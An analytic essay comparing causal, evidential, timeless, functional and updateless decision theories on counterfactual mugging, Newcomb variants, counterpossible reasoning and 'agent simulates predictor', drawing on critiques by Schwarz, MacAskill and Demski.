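A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows the rules, and the coin has landed tails.

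Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under published FDT, UDT1 and UDT1.1, the agent evaluates her options from this standpoint even after the coin has landed, so she pays. By the TDT formula, she considers only the cases where the coin landed tails. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so she refuses. An agent following the updateful reading of FDT does the same.

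The order of updating and supposing makes no difference here because the coin does not depend on the agent's function. Supposing an output does not change how the coin landed if she has already conditioned on tails, and it leaves the chance of tails at one half if she has not.

The first condition for a harmless observation therefore holds, but the second fails because the agent's payoff on heads depends on her output on tails. The second condition also failed in the version of Newcomb's problem with a coloured light, but there leaving the $1,000 on red was better for the agent on both colours. Here paying costs her $100 on tails and earns her $10,000 on heads, so her decision depends on whether she still counts the heads case.

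The predictor can be imperfect. If she forecasts correctly with probability *r*, paying raises the agent's chance of a reward on heads from 1 − *r* to *r*. Before the toss, that increase is worth 5,000(2*r* − 1) dollars, against an average cost of $50. An agent following an updateless rule therefore pays if *r* is above 0.505.

The theories again disagree because only some of them condition on the observation. A TDT agent would give the same answer even if she compared policies, since she would still evaluate each policy by what it does when the coin lands tails. The formulas give these verdicts in the three problems.

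| Rule | Both boxes full | Letter about termites | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple EDT | Take both | Pay | Refuse |
| CDT | Take both | Refuse | Refuse |
| TDT as reconstructed; updateful FDT | Take both | Pay | Refuse |
| TDT, updating before supposing | Leave the $1,000, unless she had thought this very unlikely | Refuse | Refuse |
| Published FDT; policy version of FDT; UDT1; UDT1.1 | Leave the $1,000 | Refuse | Pay |

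The reconstructed TDT formula gives the same verdicts as simple EDT in these three problems, but not in the smoking lesion. A defender of TDT has good reason to prefer the other order.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT advises its followers to stop using it, and the same objection can be raised against a TDT agent who refuses to pay. If she heard about the game before the toss, she would spend up to $4,950 to bind herself to pay, but once she saw tails, she would rather not be bound. She can reply, as some causal theorists do, that the two decisions differ because she learned something in between.

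### Are acts and policies different questions?

Some philosophers think that the updateful and updateless theories don't really disagree. On this view, TDT, CDT and EDT are about which act is best in the agent's present situation, and UDT is about which policy would have been best to adopt, so paying the $100 can be part of the best policy and still be the wrong act. MacAskill similarly suggests that we can assess acts, dispositions and rules separately and reach a different verdict on each. Schwarz places FDT in a family of non-standard theories with Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and Meacham's "cohesive expected utility theory".

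The proposal is better put as a distinction between what is best given everything the agent now knows and what was best given what she knew at the start. The labels "act" and "policy" don't quite fit the disagreement, because UDT1 and published FDT compare single outputs, yet agents who follow them pay the $100. These two theories differ from TDT in that they judge an output by its expected value before the observation.

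Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, rejects the reconciliation. He argues that an agent's beliefs and available acts at the moment of choice are only part of a decision problem. A full description should also include what happens when we put a given decision procedure into the story, including what a predictor finds when she asks what the procedure would do elsewhere. Without this, he says, we can't explain what is wrong with the smoking lesion, because we can't tell from a CDT agent's beliefs and options alone that the story's statistics could not be accurate for agents like her.

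Demski then asks what it takes for an agent's beliefs to fit the story she is in. A weaker standard requires her beliefs to be accurate only when she really makes the observation. The transparent-boxes problem meets that standard whichever procedure she uses, and procedures that leave the $1,000 earn more on average. He concludes that if we compare procedures by their average results, the ones that take both boxes still do worse, even when we ask about acts instead of policies.

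A stricter standard also covers agents whom the predictor only imagines. Such an agent can't be certain that the full box in front of her is real, which can make updating harmless. Suppose the predictor works by simulation, and the agent cares only about the money her real self receives. If she is in the simulation, leaving the $1,000 gains her real self at least $999,000. If not, it costs her $1,000. Even a CDT agent would leave the $1,000 if she thought the chance of being simulated was above one in a thousand. Demski prefers the weaker standard because it seems to allow more problems, but he is open to the idea that the two are equally general.

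Demski's other argument is that an agent is many decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not set those decisions against one another. An agent who would pay to bind her later self, and whose later self would pay to escape, looks more like two agents in conflict. But he allows an exception that bears on counterfactual mugging. An agent might care about money only in the world she actually lives in, so that learning how the coin landed tells her part of what she values. She could then refuse to pay while her decisions still shared a purpose. Demski says he has not fully worked out this idea.

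Neither argument will persuade a causal theorist who denies that average winnings measure rationality. Demski also concedes that an updateless agent needs a prior, which the description of a decision problem doesn't supply. If the predictor replaces the coin with the parity of a distant digit of pi, the agent's answer depends on whether her prior already includes that digit. She refuses to pay if it does and the digit means "tails", but pays if her prior gives odd and even equal probability.

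However, the agent can't decide what to do just from knowing that the theories are answers to different questions. She can accept that keeping the $100 is best given her present knowledge and that handing it over is best given her prior, but she must do one or the other.

The three theories can't disagree in this way on the four original problems, because no observation in those problems is relevant to the decision. The best act after an observation is also the act that the best policy prescribes for that observation.

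Even with the box closed, a causal theorist recommends committing to one box before the prediction and taking both afterwards. She does so because only the commitment can affect the prediction, not because the agent has seen anything in between.

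## When two processes count as the same computation

The proof that TDT, FDT and UDT agree assumes that all three use the same dependence map. None of the theories includes a method for drawing one, and the descriptions of the four problems include little detail about how the predictor, or Death, makes a forecast. If followers of the three theories drew different maps, they could disagree even when nobody had observed anything.

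### Supposing that a function returned something else

A function has a fixed output for each input, so under all three theories the agent supposes something logically impossible whenever she considers an output other than the actual one.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that mathematicians already reason from false assumptions in proofs by contradiction, but that their method is useless here. They accept whatever follows from the assumption, so if the function in fact returns "one-box", they could derive any conclusion from the assumption that it returns "two-box".

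1. Since the function returns "one-box", either it returns "one-box" or the closed box contains a round square.
2. Now suppose that it returns "two-box", and therefore not "one-box".
3. Then the closed box contains a round square.

The same steps would prove that the box is empty, or that it holds $1,000,000, so an agent who reasoned like this could not compare her options.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still be coherent when she supposes that her function returns "two-box". The agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But the axioms and her source code together entail that the function returns "one-box", so coherence would require her to be certain of that too. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem about maximising expected utility covers FDT, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

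Another worry is whether changing FDT's output in one problem would also change its outputs in others. If it would, Schwarz says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. For example, an agent facing a predictor who tosses a coin should take both boxes, which gains her $1,000. But suppose that changing her output here to "two-box" would also change it for a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which would cost her $979,000 on average. If she thought she had more than about a 0.1% chance of also meeting the better predictor, she would take only one box from the coin-tosser and give up the $1,000.

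In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill tries a different reading, in which the agent imagines the closest world where the false statement is true. He thinks a world with different arithmetic would have radically different laws of nature, and so no atoms and nothing of value. On this reading, whatever the agent did would be right according to the rule, because every alternative to her actual output would lead to a worthless world.

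Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people manage this kind of reasoning well enough. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. This is a fair reply to the charge that nobody could follow FDT, but it doesn't show that followers of TDT, FDT and UDT would answer the narrow questions the same way.

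Logicians have ways to stop everything from following from a falsehood. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) divide worlds into those that obey classical logic and "anti-logical" worlds that need not. Huang and Wen consider a world where gold has atomic number 50 metaphysically impossible, but it obeys classical logic, so we can reason about it normally and conclude that gold would be a metal. In an anti-logical world, a statement and its negation may both be true. "If A, then B" is true when B holds in all the worlds that a "selection function" picks out for A.

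This blocks the proof about the round square, but it doesn't settle what the agent should expect. Huang and Wen place almost no restrictions on which worlds the function selects when A is logically impossible, or on what is true in them. "If my function returned 'two-box', the closed box would be empty" is therefore true in some of their models and false in others. The agent could instead keep classical logic and give up some arithmetic, but she would have to decide which. In either case, someone has to supply the selection function, just as someone has to supply FDT's dependence map.

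Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", an ordinary statement that might have been true. This avoids the problems about logic and probability, but she must still decide what else would be different if she were that kind of agent. If she supposes that she is the kind of person who smokes, for example, she must decide whether to suppose that she also has the lesion.

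### Conditioning or intervening

Dai would have the agent treat "my source code returns 'two-box'" as a statement she is unsure of and condition on it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) warn that conditioning on a program's output could bring back many of EDT's difficulties.

Suppose an agent will receive an envelope whatever she does. It contains $1,000 if a certain very large number N is prime, and nothing if it isn't. She can also accept or decline a further $10. Nobody has predicted her choice and she has observed nothing, but her source code includes a routine that uses N in a way she hasn't worked out. Before deciding, she thinks N is 50% likely to be prime. She would put the chance at 60% if her code returns "decline" and 40% if it returns "accept".

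- Conditioning: declining is worth 0.6 × 1,000 = $600, and accepting is worth 0.4 × 1,000 + 10 = $410.
- Intervening, with no arrow from her output to N: declining is worth $500, and accepting is worth $510.

A UDT agent with these probabilities turns down the $10, while TDT and FDT agents accept it. Accepting is surely right, since her choice doesn't affect whether N is prime. The example is a mathematical counterpart of the smoking lesion, and a defender of UDT could adapt Eells's reply to that problem by arguing that an agent who understood her own code well enough would no longer treat her output as evidence about N.

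Intervention can also go wrong in Newcomb's problem itself. Suppose the agent's function, F, and the predictor's program, G, are different programs whose outputs match 99% of the time because both rely on a third routine, H. A natural map has one arrow from H to F and another from H to G. An FDT agent who supposes that F returns "two-box" cuts the arrow into F and leaves H and G unchanged. The closed box is then equally likely to be full whatever F returns, so she takes both boxes, as does a TDT agent who uses the same map. A UDT agent who conditions on F's output expects G's to match it, so she expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, and takes one.

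An FDT agent would take one box if the map had an arrow from F to G. Defenders of FDT can say that the map should have this arrow, because G's purpose is to find out what F returns. But "F returns 'one-box'" and "G returns 'one-box'" are both mathematical facts, and neither happens before the other. With ordinary causes, we can often tell which way an arrow points by changing one thing and watching the other, but nobody can change what F returns to see whether G's output changes too.

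The main attraction of conditioning is that it doesn't require specifying which variables depend on which, but it cannot distinguish a forecast from a coincidence such as the one involving N. Intervention can, but only after someone has specified those dependencies.

### Whether there is a fact about what a process computes

To draw the map, the agent must also identify which processes in the world run her decision function. Soares and Fallenstein ask how she would recognise that an opponent runs the same algorithm if someone had written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. They treat this as a hard practical problem, but MacAskill argues that often no fact determines which algorithm a physical process runs.

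MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except for its minus signs. Where the first shows 7336, the second shows −7336. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign of the answer. If it marks a positive number, both calculators do the same thing and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary. If so, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm is also arbitrary, and FDT recommends taking one box under one description and two boxes under another.

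The calculator example does not show this much. However we describe the two calculators, both would have displayed something else if the sum of 6288 and 1048 had been different. FDT requires only that two processes depend on the same output, not that they be identical. A predictor whose simulation printed "two-box" for every one-boxer would still fill the box for one-boxers if the predictor took each printout to mean the opposite.

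MacAskill's broader point is harder to answer. On most accounts, a process runs an algorithm if we can match its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and with enough ingenuity we can match almost any process to almost any algorithm. Part of the US economy might match the agent's decision function. An FDT agent who supposed a different output would then also have to suppose a different economy, and the effects of that could outweigh the difference in payoff between taking one box and taking two.

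A functional theorist could exclude such cases by requiring the match to be informative. Someone who learned what the agent's function returns would learn something about the prediction, but nothing about the economy unless she had already studied the economy to construct the match. This test is sensible, but it relies on what the output is evidence of, which is Dai's approach. It would also count N as depending on the agent's output in the envelope example.

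UDT has less trouble here because Dai assumes that the physical world is a program that runs the agent's code. If it is, there is a fact about where that code runs. In the 2026 discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai says the original post on UDT was quite explicit about such assumptions. Someone who shares MacAskill's doubts will ask which program the world is, and whether there is only one answer.

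Schwarz gives an example in which the result depends on which decisions count as outputs of the same function. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents in this position did not have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, and Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this position live much worse lives than CDT agents.

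This works only if father and son received the same input. Their memories and circumstances would have differed in many ways, and in Dai's theory all of an agent's memories are part of the input. If those differences count, the son can infer nothing about his father's output from his own unless the map links them. If they don't count, FDT has the consequence Schwarz describes. Even then, TDT may not have it, because the son has observed that he exists. Under the reconstructed formula, he considers only the cases in which he was born, so he decides against having children if there was some chance that his father would act differently.

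### Demski's reply

Abram Demski answers MacAskill in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He says that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for MIRI's decision theories, so some of its vagueness was deliberate, and that UDT illustrates the main points more concretely. In a single-player game, UDT recommends the policy with the highest expected value under the prior, which is well defined and doesn't require supposing anything impossible.

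Writing Newcomb's problem as a game of this kind shows why. The game uses the player's policy twice, once when the predictor consults it and once when the player chooses. The game's description lists the policies "one-box" and "two-box" without specifying which one the player has, so either is possible. Calculating what each policy earns takes only arithmetic.

This is a good answer to the charge that the recommendation to take one box makes no sense. It does less to answer MacAskill's question about when two processes count as the same computation, because the game is already written so that the predictor consults the player's own policy. That choice serves the same purpose as an arrow in the dependence map. Demski acknowledges that the approach does not handle multiple players or logical uncertainty.

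He also argues that the other decision theories have the same difficulties and that FDT at least addresses them. EDT has serious problems when an agent is a computer program that can prove too much about what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about CDT, whose graph needs a single node for the agent's act even though many transistors or neurons produce it.

The comparison is fair for EDT but weaker for CDT. A causal theorist may struggle to say exactly where the agent ends and the world begins, but on any reasonable boundary the agent cannot influence a predictor who left yesterday, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes. FDT's recommendation, by contrast, depends on which processes one counts as the same computation.

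In July 2026, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposed a "pragmatic" version of FDT designed to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections. It grants that FDT is underdefined but holds that clearly defined variants can do what FDT was meant to do. It also argues that there is no sharp line between decision theory and game theory when predictors forecast what an agent would do in situations that may never arise.

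### Predictors who go by outward signs

MacAskill argues that even if we could always tell which processes run the agent's function, most predictors would not run it. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or know how the agent has behaved before. She might also paint the open box the agent's favourite colour to tempt the agent to take it. None of this involves modelling the agent's reasoning, so FDT would treat the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT does not recommend one-boxing, as its defenders want, in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

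The example of the Scots is less damaging to FDT than it looks, because the predictor's method matters to evidential theorists too. Suppose that 80% of Scots take one box, 80% of the English take both, and the predictor fills the opaque box for Scots only. The predictor is then right 80% of the time. A Scottish agent who knows all this knows that her opaque box is full. She takes both boxes whether she follows FDT or simple EDT, because once she takes her nationality into account, her choice is no further evidence about what the box contains.

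If the agent knows only that the predictor is right 80% of the time, she has to consider how the predictor might achieve this accuracy. As before, an agent following any of the three theories takes one box if *g*, her probability that the predictor has modelled her decision function, is above one in a thousand.

That threshold treats the predictor as either perfect or irrelevant. Chris_Leong (2018), in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, doubts that real predictors are like that, since they would probably predict some algorithms better than others. A predictor who is accurate about most people might be unable to predict an FDT agent. The relevant measure is her accuracy with agents like the one making the choice, and an overall record of 80% is little evidence of that.

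MacAskill's objection is strongest when the agent cannot tell whether she has the sign the predictor uses. Suppose the predictor relies on a subtle feature of people's handwriting that is common among one-boxers. A simple EDT agent who doesn't know whether her handwriting has this feature takes one box. TDT and FDT agents take both, because the feature would be the same whatever their functions returned. A UDT agent could take one box or both, depending on whether she regards her program's output as evidence about her handwriting.

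MacAskill reports that Demski suggested accepting two-boxing in cases like these. This is consistent, since FDT agents smoke in the smoking lesion problem for the same reason. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation. That is true of the evidential argument for one-boxing, but the argument from the two calculators always relied on a shared computation.

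MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where there isn't one. A physical condition might cause people to take one box and also, by a separate route, cause their boxes to be full. FDT treats this like the lesion case and recommends taking two boxes. But if the second route runs through a person who looks at the condition, works out what it will make the agent do, and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends taking one. There are intermediate cases in which the person understands less and less of what she is doing, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change from one case to the next should reverse the right answer.

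A small change can reverse the right answer under any theory that compares expected utilities. The traveller choosing between the motorway and the coast road should change her mind when the toll rises a cent past the point at which the roads are equally good. If the cases differ in how likely it is that the person has modelled the agent's reasoning, FDT's advice likewise changes when *g* passes one in a thousand. But *g* measures uncertainty about a fact, so it does not apply if the agent knows everything about the person in the middle and there is still no fact about whether she runs the agent's function.

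### When the agent can work out the forecast

In the problem known on LessWrong as "agent simulates predictor", the agent is a more powerful reasoner than the predictor. The predictor cannot simulate her, but it predicts her choice accurately by reasoning about her in general terms. The agent knows the predictor's program, G, and has enough computing power to run it, so she can work out what is in the closed box without opening it.

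Suppose she runs G and it returns "one-box", so the opaque box is full. If she treats that result as settled, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If G returns "two-box" instead, taking one box is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1,000. She therefore takes both boxes either way. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so the opaque box is empty.

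She has in effect made the second box transparent. The coincidence proof for Newcomb's problem relied on her having only one possible observation. The result of her calculation acts as a further observation, and that result depends on how she would respond to it. Declining to update on what she sees doesn't solve the problem, because G's output is a mathematical fact that she can learn without seeing anything.

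Classical probability creates a further problem for UDT because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of one from the start. A UDT agent with such a prior already knows what G returns. Conditioning on her own program's output cannot change that probability, so as long as she gives both outputs some chance, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better to her. If the map has an arrow from F to G, the rules then give the following verdicts.

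| Rule | What it does with the calculated forecast | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| TDT as reconstructed | Conditions on it as an observation | Take both |
| TDT, updating before supposing | Learns from it, then recalculates it for each output | Take one, unless she had thought this very unlikely |
| Published FDT | Recalculates it for each output | Take one |
| UDT, with a prior that includes the forecast | Holds it fixed | Take both |
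| UDT, with a prior from before the calculation | Leaves it open | Take one |

The three theories can therefore disagree in Newcomb's problem with the box closed, and so can two versions of UDT. An agent who updates on her own calculations would pay not to run G, just as she would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes.

The verdict for published FDT is also less secure than it appears in the table. The predictor's forecast depends on what the agent will do, so the map needs an arrow from F to G. But the agent runs G before deciding, so the map also needs an arrow from G to F, and Pearl's method does not normally allow such loops. Comparing policies avoids the loop. A policy specifies what the agent would do after calculating each possible forecast. The forecast depends on the policy, and her act depends on both the policy and the forecast.

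A perfect predictor cannot coexist with an agent who calculates the forecast and then does the opposite, because she would make every forecast wrong. If G always finishes and the agent can always run it, no predictor can be infallible about her.

### Logical updatelessness

An agent is *logically updateless* if she judges her policies from a standpoint that comes before her calculations as well as her observations. In a comment under Chris_Leong's post, jessicata says that such an agent commits to a policy early in "logical time" when this increases expected utility. Logical time is the order in which reasoners work things out, which can differ from the order of events in clock time. If the agent commits early enough, a predictor with little computing power can discover the commitment. She can still run G, but she has already decided to take one box whatever it returns.

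The agent can follow a policy of acting on the result of a calculation, just as with Dai's urn she can follow a policy of stating a different probability after seeing a red ball. She only has to judge the policy as she would have before she knew the result.

It is hard to decide how early that standpoint should be. If the agent already knows what G returns, she takes both boxes. But if she knows almost no mathematics, she cannot yet tell that G's output reliably matches her own choice. She might think G no more likely to match it than a coin toss, and one-boxing looks better only if the probability of a match is above 50.05%. The standpoint therefore has to come after she can see that the predictor is reliable but before she has worked out the forecast. The formulas for UDT1 and UDT1.1 do not specify that moment.

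Committing early is risky when the other party may do the same. Soares and Fallenstein describe Vladimir Slepnev's game between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so he writes 9 and trusts his opponent to foresee it. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, the best reply to 9. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse.

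A logically updateless agent might commit to writing 5 before working out what the human will do. If the human foresees this, his best reply is also 5, and the agent gets $5 instead of $1. If he doesn't foresee it and writes 9, both get nothing. The commitment is better for her against a human who would otherwise write 9 only if the chance that he foresees it is above one in five. He can reason the same way about committing to 9, and if he commits without waiting to see what she does, her commitment to 5 leaves them both with nothing.
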